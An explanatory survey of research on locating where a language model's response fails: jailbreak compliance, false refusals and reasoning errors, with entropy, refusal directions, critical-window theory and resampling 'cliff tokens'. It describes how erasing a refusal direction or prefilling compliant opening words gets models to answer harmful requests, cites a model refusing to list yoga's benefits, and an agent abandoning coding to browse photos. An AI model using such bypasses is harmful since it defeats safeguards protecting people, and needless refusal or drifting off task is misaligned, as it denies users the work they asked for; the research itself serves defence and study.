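# Locating where in a language model's output a refusal, a jailbreak or a chain of reasoning fails

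## How a response is generated, and what it means to locate a failure in it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Some of what these models write is bad, such as instructions for a crime, a refusal to help with a harmless chore, or a wrong answer after a page of algebra. Most tests score only the finished text. In a newer line of research, researchers try to find the token, sentence or stretch of the response where it went wrong.

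Researchers look for the point of failure in four main ways. They restart the model from successive points in its own response and count how often the new continuation ends well. They read the probabilities the model gave to each token. They train small classifiers on its internal state, and they change that state at a chosen position to see whether the outcome changes. With a reliable location, a developer could halt a bad response while the model is still writing it, or aim further training at the few tokens that matter. The methods often give different locations, partly because "where it failed" has several meanings.

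### From scores to text

Given some text, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, uses the example "So long and thanks for". Its illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

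The software running the model then picks one token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, here "all". Under sampling it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "your" comes up about once in seven draws. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the extended text. After "all", the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

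Each new token depends on the whole *prefix*, which is the prompt plus the response written so far. A single token can therefore redirect everything after it. A model can write "wait, that is wrong", but the wrong passage stays in the prefix. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model working out who the British head of state is. The model names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. The earlier words make the name nearly certain by the time the model reaches it, so high confidence in the last few tokens is poor evidence that the answer was certain from the start.

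### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe next-token distributions, and a toy example shows what each measures. Suppose a safety-trained model has read a harmful request and must choose the first word of its response from only four options. The last column gives the model's probabilities for those words when the same request comes inside a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

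| Opening word | Logit, plain request | Probability, plain request | Probability, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2.08 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Sure | 1.39 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| I | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Here | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

Raising *e* to each of the four logits gives 8, 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 16. Dividing each of these numbers by 16 gives the probabilities in the third column.

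*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible tokens. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the plain request gives 0.5×1 + 0.25×2 + 0.125×3 + 0.125×3 = 1.75 bits. The entropy is 0 if one word has all the probability, and 2 bits if all four words are equally likely. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, in which case 1.75 bits becomes 1.21 nats.

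The jailbreak column has the same four numbers in a different order, so its entropy is also 1.75 bits, even though the most likely opening has changed from an apology to an agreement. To detect that change, we can compare the probabilities word by word using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log(p/q). With the plain request as P and the jailbreak as Q, "Sorry" contributes 0.5×2 = 1, "Sure" −0.25, "I" 0 and "Here" −0.125, for a total of 0.625 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.5 bits, so the direction of the comparison matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Computing it at each position of the same response shows where the predictions of two models, or of one model under two prompts, differ. A cruder measure, the *compliance–refusal margin*, tracks only the gap between the scores of compliance words and refusal words.

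### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that researchers study, before it computes the logits. It represents each token as a long vector. Every layer updates that vector by adding information from earlier tokens and the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an *activation*, or hidden state. The model computes the logits from the last layer's vectors. Activations can therefore carry information that has not yet appeared in the text.

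A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse. Researchers collect activations from many responses with known outcomes, fit the classifier, and test it on new responses. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be relying on simpler cues. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, point out that solution length, answer format and problem difficulty all predict whether the answer is right, so a probe could score well by detecting only those.

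In the best-known finding of this kind, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) averaged a model's activations separately over harmful and harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space along which refused and answered requests differ. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and erasing it made them answer harmful ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

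Later work has found more than the single direction in that title. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, covering safety refusals, requests with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests refused by mistake. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 raised its refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. A single refusal direction also has less influence on reasoning models, which write out a *chain of thought* before their final answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that erasing it from four such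 models increased harmful compliance less reliably than in ordinary chat models and also damaged their general abilities.

### Three failures and the verdicts on them

Harmful compliance under a jailbreak is the failure that safety researchers study most. A second failure is a wrong decision about whether to refuse when nobody is attacking the model. Joad and colleagues sort responses by whether the model should refuse the request and whether it does, so the two possible errors are answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. Refusing a harmless request is called a *false refusal*, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The third failure is a wrong answer at the end of a chain of thought.

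The usual measure for jailbreaks is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful response. A judge, often another language model, labels each finished response. The choice of label matters because a response without stock refusal phrases can still be incoherent or harmless, so Arditi and colleagues scored responses separately for refusal phrases and for harmful content.

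However, a label on the finished text does not record timing. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes three histories that are all labelled a "success". Signs of refusal may have appeared briefly in the model's scores and then faded, appeared too late to matter, or never appeared. A defence that strengthens an early sign of refusal could help in the first case but not in the last, where there is no sign to strengthen, so two attacks with equal success rates may need different remedies.

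Accuracy on final answers has the same defect. Subhnil and colleagues distinguish three situations behind a wrong answer. The problem may be beyond the model, so hardly any attempt from the start succeeds. The model may have been able to reach the right answer throughout the attempt, so trying again would probably help. Or one step partway through may have ruined an attempt that could still have succeeded. On hard mathematics problems, with two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, problems beyond the model made up the largest share of the wrong answers, and those answers had no turning point to find.

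A model's reasoning can also fail when its final answer is correct, and grading only the answer misses these failures. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models solve 79 hard physics questions step by step. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of those 154 contained a reasoning error.

### Five places where one solution fails

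In an invented problem, a theatre charges £12 a ticket, takes 20% off the tickets for groups of ten or more, and adds one £6 booking fee per order. What does a group of 15 pay? The tickets come to £180, the discount reduces that to £144, and the fee brings the total to £150. A model might write the solution below. The right-hand column gives its *success probability* after each step, which is the chance that a continuation sampled from that point ends in the correct answer. Before the first step it was 0.80.

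| Step | What the model writes | Success probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fifteen tickets at £12 come to £180. | 0.85 |
| 2 | Now work out what each person pays. | 0.40 |
| 3 | With 20% off, a ticket costs £9.60. | 0.45 |
| 4 | With the £6 booking fee, each person pays £15.60. | 0.15 |
| 5 | Fifteen people at £15.60 come to £234. | 0.02 |
| 6 | The group pays £234. | 0.00 |

**Where the visible mistake is.** A teacher would circle step 4, which charges each person a fee that the group pays only once. Yeadon and colleagues look for the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the science or the solution's own earlier reasoning. An abandoned approach does not count as an error unless it includes a false statement. They deliberately did not ask which step did most to cause the final answer, because that requires a second, less reliable judgement.

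Experts disagree even on the simpler question. In their pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Steps that follow an error are also hard to label. Step 5 correctly multiplies a wrong number, so whether it counts as right depends on whether it is judged by itself or by what it contributes to the answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids this problem by discarding everything after the first incorrect step.

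**Success stops being likely** at step 2, which contains no false statement. The step steers the solution towards an amount per person, and most continuations from there mishandle the fee. To find this point, researchers have to let the model finish the solution many times from each prefix and count the correct answers. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cliff Tokens* with 64 continuations per token. They call a token a *cliff token* if the success probability drops there by more than sampling noise explains.

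After step 4 the model still has a 15% chance of correcting itself, but after step 5 it has almost none. Subhnil and colleagues define the *unrecoverable step* as the first step at which V\* is 0.1 or less, where V\*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t is the highest success probability at step t or any later step in the same solution. They include later steps because the probability can drop temporarily and rise again when the model checks its work. In their example, a solution starts with a sound approach but then makes a sign error, after which no continuation succeeds, so the error occurs at the unrecoverable step.

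The token at which a solution becomes very unlikely to recover is often not the one that human annotators mark as the error. In an early test on single tokens, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024, *Critical Tokens Matter*) looked for the first token from which none of 64 continuations succeeded and after which the success rate stayed below 5%. This token differed from the marked error in 65 of 100 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and in 87 of 100 wrong solutions to competition problems. It came before the marked error in 33 of the grade-school solutions and after it in 32. In the competition solutions, it came before in 56 and after in 31. A choice of word can be enough to make a solution fail before it contains any error. In one of their examples, the model writes "owed" where "paid" could still have led to a correct answer, and every continuation from "owed" goes wrong.

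**Where failure is easiest to predict.** Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, use only the token probabilities. They summarise the model's uncertainty, including its entropy, over the first 128 tokens of each solution, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and train a classifier at each length to tell failing solutions from successful ones. If a classifier does better with some prefix than with the full text, the length that gives the best result is the *commitment point*. It is a property of a model and a set of problems, so it can't be found from a single solution. Finding it for the theatre problem would require many similar solutions. Suppose the classifier does best on them with the text up to step 3. This would mean that the signs of failure are clearest by then and later text obscures them, even though step 3 contains no error and the success probability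 rises slightly there.

**Where an intervention restores the right behaviour.** The same solution can be corrected at more than one step. Rewriting step 4 so that each person pays a 40p share of the fee leads to £150, and so does replacing step 2 with "Now take 20% off the total." *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which studies groups of cooperating AI agents, calls a step a decisive error if correcting it turns the failed run into a success. If there are several, it picks the earliest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares such decisive steps with the step where a run first strayed towards failure, and does not expect an exact match, because the two answer different questions.

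Interventions on activations widen the choice further. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied the activation of one token from a written chain of thought into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same grade-school problem immediately. The Llama model they tested got 8.7% of the problems right when it answered immediately without copying. With copying, at least one choice of token and layer produced the correct answer for 99.5% of problems, including nearly all those that its own chain of thought had got wrong. This is a generous standard, because the choices covered every token and about half the layers. Some of the effect also came from simply disturbing the run, since 20.7% still gave the correct answer when the researchers replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same size.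 But most of the successes did depend on what the copied activation contained. In the theatre problem, copying an activation from step 1 might well produce the correct answer even though step 1 is entirely correct, so a successful repair does not necessarily show where the fault began.

The five questions also apply to jailbreaks and refusals if "refuses the harmful request" or "answers the harmless one" replaces "gets the right answer". In a jailbroken response, the visible mistake is the first harmful sentence, but a refusal may have been unlikely for some time before it. In a false refusal, the visible mistake is often the first word, so anything that led to it is in the prompt or, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note for reasoning models, in the chain of thought.

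## Why a response can be decided within a few tokens

In the theatre problem, a sentence with nothing false in it cut the chance of a correct answer from 0.85 to 0.40. Other failures are just as sudden. Anthropic's model Claude was operating a computer in a demonstration when it stopped coding and began to browse photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, give a mathematical account of such switches. They call a short stretch of generation that settles some feature of the final output a *critical window*. The term comes from research on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. A feature such as the kind of object shown can emerge within a few of those steps.

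### A response as a draw from a mixture

The theory sorts a model's possible responses to a prompt into groups, or modes, such as safe and harmful responses or right and wrong solutions. Each mode has a weight, which is the share of responses that belong to it, and its own probabilities for each possible text. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, write the mixture for jailbreaks as

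P(y | x) = λ·P_h(y | x) + (1 − λ)·P_s(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and y the response, P_h and P_s are the probabilities in the harmful and safe modes, and λ is the weight of the harmful mode. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) had already used a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and proved that a prompt can change their weights.

Each token of the response also changes the weights of the two modes, by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds of the harmful mode by the token's probability in that mode divided by its probability in the safe one. If the harmful mode starts with a weight of 1%, and each token is ten times as probable in the harmful mode as in the safe one, the harmful mode's weight rises to just over 50% after two tokens and about 91% after three.

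| Tokens written | Odds, harmful to safe | Weight of the harmful mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |

In this theory, an outcome is decided once nearly all continuations of the prefix share it. Four tokens are enough to make a very unlikely outcome nearly certain. The model doesn't need a mechanism that selects a mode beforehand, because sampling from the mixture one token at a time gives exactly the same distribution of texts as picking a mode at random and then writing in it.

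We can sort a model's possible responses by any property of the finished text and call the result a mixture. A stronger assumption is that the groups differ enough in wording for a prefix to show which group a response belongs to. Zhang and colleagues looked for two such groups, or modes, by collecting activations from the responses of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, while varying the examples in its prompt. They fitted one to four clusters to the data and compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra clusters (lower scores are better). Two clusters scored 96,813, against 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four. These scores favour two modes in this model, but the prompts may have helped to create them, since the researchers chose examples that pushed the model towards harmful or safe behaviour.

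### Cutting a response and resampling

Li and colleagues study the mixture with a thought experiment that researchers can also run. The experimenter cuts some tokens off the end of a finished response from one group, and the model writes a new ending. If the response was a story about a cat and only the last sentence is cut, the new version will almost certainly be about a cat too. If the cut goes back past the first mention of the cat, the new story may be about a dog.

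To compare groups of texts, the theory uses the *total variation distance* (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. In the earlier table, the opening-word probabilities for the plain request and the jailbreak differ by 0.375, 0.25, 0 and 0.125, so their TV is half of 0.75, or 0.375.

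Suppose a model writes stories about cats, dogs and ships. Let S_init be the cat stories and S_target the larger group of pet stories, meaning those about cats or dogs. Choose a small error ε. Two quantities, both counted in tokens removed from the end, then describe how far one can cut:

- T_start is the largest cut after which the prefixes of pet stories are still almost completely distinct from those of ship stories (TV of at least 1 − ε²).
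- T_end is the smallest cut after which the prefixes of cat stories are nearly indistinguishable from those of pet stories in general (TV of at most ε).

Theorem 2 of the paper covers every cut between T_end and T_start. If the model resamples from a cat story after such a cut, the distance between the new stories and ordinary pet stories is at most

ε·(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the weight of everything outside the target group divided by the weight of the target group. The cut has removed the evidence for a cat but kept the evidence for a pet, so the new stories contain cats and dogs in their usual proportions and hardly any ships. With ε = 0.05 and pets making up half of all stories, W is 1 and the bound is about 0.085.

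The proof splits this distance into two parts. The first comes from the difference between prefixes of cat stories and prefixes of pet stories, which is at most ε after a cut of at least T_end. The model continues a given prefix the same way whichever kind of story it came from, so the finished stories also differ by at most ε. The second part is the chance that the model continues the prefix of a pet story as a ship story. After a cut of at most T_start, very few of these prefixes could also have opened a ship story, which keeps this part below max(1, W)·ε/√2. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

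Li and colleagues apply the theorem twice to get a critical window. After a small cut, every new ending is still about a cat. After a larger one, the new endings cover the whole range of pets. The window lies between the largest cut that keeps every ending about a cat and the smallest cut that restores the whole range. A response can have several windows, as when a story settles first on a pet, then on a cat, then on what happens to the cat.

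The bound is empty if T_end is larger than T_start, and Li and colleagues point out that nothing in general prevents this. For example, solutions to a geometry problem might use either algebra or a drawing. The methods differ from the first line, but right and wrong solutions differ only from the fifth. S_init is the set of right solutions by algebra, and S_target is the set of all right solutions. A cut that hides the method must go back to the first line, which also hides whether the solution was right. No cut leaves the method open while keeping the solution right, so the theorem gives no useful bound in this case.

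The bound is also weak when the target group is rare. If the group makes up 1% of responses, W is 99 and the bound becomes 71ε. With ε = 0.05 that is about 3.5, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1. A prefix that fits both groups most likely belongs to the common one, so a rare group has to be far more distinctive for the bound to be useful. This matters for jailbreaks because safety training is meant to make harmful responses rare.

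### Jailbreaks and the opening words

In the paper's model of a jailbreak, the harmful and safe modes separate at the start, because the safe mode always opens with some form of refusal. Suppose a harmful response is 200 tokens long and every safe response is recognisable as a refusal within its first five tokens. If up to 195 tokens are cut from the end and regenerated, at least the first five remain, and because they are compliant, nearly every new ending is harmful again. If all 200 are cut, only the prompt remains, and the probability that the new response is harmful returns to the harmful mode's original weight, perhaps 1%.

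The Yellowstone incident follows the same pattern, but the split comes later. The coding mode and the browsing mode are identical until the agent first looks for pictures, so the window starts there.

Li and colleagues tested the jailbreak case on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a prefilling attack, which fixes the first words of the response. The probability of a harmful response jumped after only a few tokens were fixed. This fits the theory, and one would also expect it if safety training mainly shapes a model's first few words.

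The model of a jailbreak is still idealised. It assumes that a harmful opening almost never occurs in the safe mode, which is also why the rarity of the harmful mode doesn't undermine it. But softmax gives every token some probability, so a real language model can begin to comply and then refuse, unless its software discards unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues note that training on corrected responses makes such recoveries more common.

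Their theory also suggests a way to detect jailbreaks. If a text is much more probable in the harmful mode than in the model as a whole, the model has probably entered that mode. Nobody can observe the two modes separately, so Li and colleagues used a stand-in for the harmful one, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that someone had altered to stop it refusing. For each jailbreak and each harmless conversation, they calculated separate log-likelihood ratios for the prompt and the response. Each ratio is the log-probability of the text under the altered model minus that under the original. They set the threshold for each so that 1% of harmless cases raised a false alarm.

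For five of the seven types of jailbreak, the better of the two ratios caught between 6% and 10%, which is the basis for the paper's statement that recall, the share of jailbreaks caught, was 5 to 10 times the false positive rate. It caught about 3% of the other two types. Flagging text to which the original model assigned a low probability worked better on five of the seven types, and a classifier trained on activations caught 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered model may be a poor stand-in for the harmful mode.

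A likelihood ratio can do much better when it uses activations. *Before the Last Token* (2026) fitted one statistical model to activation sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then compared how likely a new prompt's activations were under each. Among jailbreaks missed by a probe that used only the prompt's last token, the ratio caught 236 of 250 for a Llama model, 106 of 118 for a Mistral model and 310 of 328 for OLMo3. So comparing two modes can work, and the earlier test was probably weak because of how it represented them. However, both tests classify a whole text and don't locate a window within it.

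### Solving a problem as a random walk

The first word of a wrong solution rarely shows that the solution is wrong. Li and colleagues model this case as a random walk on the number line, where each step of the solution moves the walk up or down by one. The model has solved the problem if the walk reaches +A, and has arrived at a wrong answer if it reaches −A. Each step goes up with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak mode.

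A single step says almost nothing about the mode. After n steps the strong mode has moved the walk up by 2Δn on average, while random variation has moved it by about √n in either direction. The drift overtakes the noise when 2Δn exceeds √n, which happens after about 1/(4Δ²) steps. The total length of the solution, T, does not enter into it. The paper's exact result puts the window, counted in steps written, between

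ε²/Δ² − 2  and  ln(2/ε²)/(2Δ²)

so its width grows in proportion to 1/Δ². The result requires that 2Δ < 0.01, that ε² < 0.001·(0.5 − Δ)(0.5 + Δ), and that A is larger than the upper end of the window.

With Δ = 0.004 and ε = 0.015, 2Δ is 0.008 and ε² is 0.000225, just under the limit of about 0.00025. The window runs from about step 12 to about step 284,000, so A = 300,000 meets the last condition. The walk rises by an average of 0.008 places per step and needs about 37.5 million steps to reach A, so the mode is clear before 1% of the solution is complete. Guessing the mode from whether the walk is above or below zero would be right about 51% of the time after 12 steps, 84% after 15,625 and 98% after 62,500, so most of the change happens well before the end of the window. Halving Δ to 0.002 makes the window four times as wide.

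By these figures, a window can be narrow relative to the response and still be very long. Under the paper's conditions, the upper end can't be lower than about 180,000 steps, while the solutions in its experiments were limited to 2,048 tokens. The example explains why a window's width might not depend on the solution's length, but it doesn't predict how many tokens a real window will contain.

The theorem also does not guarantee a narrow window. Li and colleagues say their theory makes very few assumptions about the distribution of texts, so it has to allow for gradual changes too. Suppose a model writes 101 random digits, and the feature is whether most of them are odd. Each digit counts equally, so the early ones barely favour either outcome, and a close count can stay undecided until the last digit. The window therefore covers almost the whole text. Experiments are needed to find out whether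 real responses have narrow windows.

### Critical windows in real chains of thought

Li and colleagues first tested a case where they knew where the choices were. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complete five sentences by choosing one of two words in each, such as whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across a ship. Over 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the same answers again rose abruptly exactly at the tokens that revealed each choice. This confirms that the definitions work as intended, though the test is easy.

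Li and colleagues ran the main experiment on the same Llama model and two others of similar size, Phi-3-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. For 400 questions from each benchmark, they cut the model's solution at several fractions of its length and sampled 100 new continuations from each cut. They counted how often the continuations reached the same final answer as the original solution, whether or not that answer was right. They recorded a critical window wherever this share rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. Such a jump is far too big to be sampling noise, because the standard error of the difference is at most 0.07. On MATH, a set of competition problems, windows appeared in 42.2% of Llama's solutions, 30.2% of Phi's and 16.6% of Qwen's.

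One of Qwen's problems asks how many quadrilaterals can be formed from the five corners of a regular pentagon and its centre. Any four of the six points will do, which gives 15. Qwen wrote that the centre had to be one of the four points, counted the ways to choose the other three, and answered 10. The critical window begins with the false claim about the centre and runs on for three sentences, to the formula for choosing three points from five. This method locates a passage, and finding a single token requires resampling at every token. The result also doesn't show what happened inside the network. Qwen may have misread the question or recalled a similar problem that required the centre, and the resampled answers would look the same in both cases.

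Solutions with critical windows were less accurate than solutions without them, for every model and benchmark. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 42 | 36 | 3 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 53 | 50 | 38 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 73 | 28 | 40 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| MATH | 41 | 36 | 46 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 45 | 38 | 26 |
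| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44 | 42 | 55 |

Part of the difference between right and wrong solutions follows from how critical windows are defined, so the difference alone doesn't show that the windows cause errors. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time. For a right solution, the share of matching answers starts at about 0.9, so it can't rise by more than 0.5 unless it falls first. For a wrong solution, the share starts at 0.1 or less and must reach about 1 by the end. A window can occur only where most continuations would have reached a different answer. It therefore marks a solution that departed from what the model was likely to do at that point, and if the model is usually right, such departures are mostly errors.

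*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides separate evidence for this. It found that visible changes of approach in a chain of thought are rare and generally harm accuracy. However, a jump in the resampled answers need not coincide with a visible change of approach, as in Qwen's pentagon solution, which keeps the same approach throughout.

The models in the main experiment are small and date from 2024, but sudden changes also occur in newer ones. *Forking Fast* (2026) uses heavy resampling to show that the distribution of final answers is smooth at almost every position but changes sharply at a few, sometimes after one token. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues stopped three reasoning models after each sentence of the chain of thought and made them answer at once. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence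 was typically 4.6 times the second largest. It came after 43% to 68% of the chain of thought, depending on the benchmark, but often after only 13% to 23% in gemma-4-26B. These figures probably overstate how common sharp jumps are, because the researchers kept only chains of thought that had raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5.

They also tested whether the text before the jump affected the final answer more than the text after it. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to a set of hard competition problems, they altered 20% of the numbers on one side of the jump. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the jump and in 95% when they came after.

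Li and colleagues compared making Llama answer at once with letting it continue, and found that immediate answers matched the original answer less often, with by far the largest gap on the two mathematics benchmarks. A partial solution can make one answer likely before the model can state it. After step 4 of the theatre problem, with each person paying £15.60, most continuations would probably end at £234. But a model that had to answer there would have to multiply 15.60 by 15 without writing anything down, so its confidence in £234 might not jump until step 5. Conversely, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that the probabilities Qwen3-4B gave to a fixed list of possible answers could settle on the eventual one before any answer was readable in the text.

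## Resampling to find the token where a solution is lost

To find the token at which a solution is lost, researchers have the model continue the solution from after each token, often sampling 64 continuations, or rollouts, from each prefix. A program checks the final answers against the known correct one, and the share that match estimates the probability of success from that prefix. A large drop from one prefix to the next suggests that the solution was lost at the token the longer prefix adds.

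### Pivotal and critical tokens

Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024), in the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, used this method to choose training data for Microsoft's model Phi-4. They called a token *pivotal* if it changed the success probability sharply in either direction, for example by 0.2 or more. In one of their examples, GPT-4o's chance of solving a competition problem rises when the model writes "negative" instead of the more likely "product". The chance falls again at a later token that the model had given a probability of only 0.12.

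Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. For example, the model can clear the fractions from an equation by cross-multiplying, or by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but the model is more likely to reach the correct answer if it cross-multiplies.

To save computing time, Abdin and colleagues compared the success probability at the two ends of a passage instead of testing every token. If the values differ by more than a fixed threshold, the search splits the passage in two and repeats the comparison on each part. It misses a drop if the probability recovers later in the same passage, because the values at the two ends are then similar. The fixed threshold also does not account for sampling noise, which is larger when there are fewer continuations.

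Lin and colleagues tested every token and defined the *critical token* as the first one from which no continuation succeeds. When they blocked that token and made the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts reached the right answer, and over 90% of the problems were solved at least once in 64 attempts, so the choice of token mattered. But an earlier token may have already lowered the success rate to 30%, and this definition ignores any drop that doesn't reach zero, such as one from 90% to 10%.

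### The cliff-token rule

Ko and colleagues designed the cliff token to catch these earlier and partial drops. Let p₁ be the estimated success probability just before a token and p₂ the estimate just after it, each from N continuations. The token is a cliff if

p₁ − p₂ > τ + 1.645·SE,  where SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/N + p₂(1 − p₂)/N]

They set N to 64 and τ, the base threshold, to 0.1. They took this τ from Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*), who counted a solution as steadily improving if its success probability never fell by more than 0.1 between neighbouring points. SE is the standard error of the difference. With a multiplier of 1.645 on SE, noise would push the estimate over the threshold in about 5% of tests if the true drop were exactly 0.1.

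In one published case, Qwen3-4B was solving a problem from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, when its estimated probability of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token. The standard error is √(0.69×0.31/64 + 0.34×0.66/64) = 0.083, so the threshold is 0.1 + 1.645×0.083, or about 0.24. The drop of 0.35 is larger, so the token is a cliff. A later token, where the estimate fell from 0.44 to 0.16, is also a cliff. The solution still reached the right answer. The model wrote "But wait" and started to correct its arithmetic, and the estimate rose to 0.80.

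The visible mistake in that solution was a miscalculated value, 443, but neither cliff occurred there. In other solutions, a cliff does occur at the visible mistake. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B factorised 1,092, it wrote a second 7 instead of a 3, and the success probability collapsed at that 7.

The threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the two probabilities. A solution whose success probability never reaches 0.18 therefore can't contain a cliff. About half of the smallest Llama model's wrong solutions never reached 0.18.

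Ko and colleagues applied the rule to seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model wrote one solution to each of 230 problems: 100 grade-school problems from GSM1K, 100 competition problems from MATH500, and all 30 from AIME 2025. The resampling took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. They found 709 cliffs in 358 of the 1,610 solutions. Of those 358, 47.2% had more than one cliff and 32.4% still ended in the right answer.

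The number of cliffs falls from 709 at τ = 0.1 to 202 at τ = 0.2 and 80 at τ = 0.4. Ko and colleagues rejected the higher values because these missed many tokens that clearly seemed to trigger a failure.

### Resampling just before and just after a cliff

To check whether cliff tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took the wrong solutions that contained a cliff token and sampled new continuations from two prefixes. One prefix stopped just before the first cliff token and the other included it. Llama-3.1-8B's one-try success rate on GSM1K was 0.60 from the shorter prefix and 0.23 from the longer one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.23 to 0.50. The table gives one-try success rates on the two larger problem sets, with the number of solutions in brackets.

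| Model | GSM1K, before → after | MATH500, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 → 0.38 (20) | 0.44 → 0.31 (21) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38 → 0.36 (4) | 0.58 → 0.43 (9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.43 → 0.28 (4) | 0.45 → 0.34 (9) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 → 0.20 (31) | 0.43 → 0.23 (22) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.59 → 0.32 (20) | 0.47 → 0.15 (21) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 → 0.23 (21) | 0.54 → 0.27 (27) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 → 0.49 (8) | 0.48 → 0.39 (14) |

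With 64 tries from just before the cliff, the models solved every one of these problems at least once. This adds little, because the definition of a cliff nearly guarantees it. The estimated success rate just before a cliff must be at least 0.18, and at that rate all 64 tries would fail about three times in a million. Restarting before the first cliff also rescued more solutions than restarting before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons, but the definition explains much of this too, because it selects places where the model was still succeeding fairly often.

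The fresh continuations are more useful as a check on the cliffs themselves. Every tested cliff had an estimated drop of at least 0.18, so if the estimates were accurate, the average gap between the two prefixes would be at least that large. The gap is 0.20 to 0.37 for the Llama models, but only 0.09 for Gemma on MATH500 and 0.02 for Qwen3-4B on GSM1K, although the last figure is based on only four solutions. The gaps are also small in some solutions that ended correctly. The average was 0.05 in 13 such solutions by Qwen3-8B on MATH500, and 0.01 in nine by Qwen3-4B. Many of the cliffs from which these models seemed to recover were probably not real drops.

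The likely cause is that the rule tests each token separately without correcting for the number of tokens in a solution. If the true success probability stayed at 0.5 throughout a solution, two estimates from 64 continuations each would differ by enough to produce a false cliff about 0.3% of the time. A solution of 300 tokens would then contain about one false cliff on average. The estimates are much less noisy when the success probability is close to 0 or 1, so false cliffs should mostly appear in solutions where success is still uncertain.

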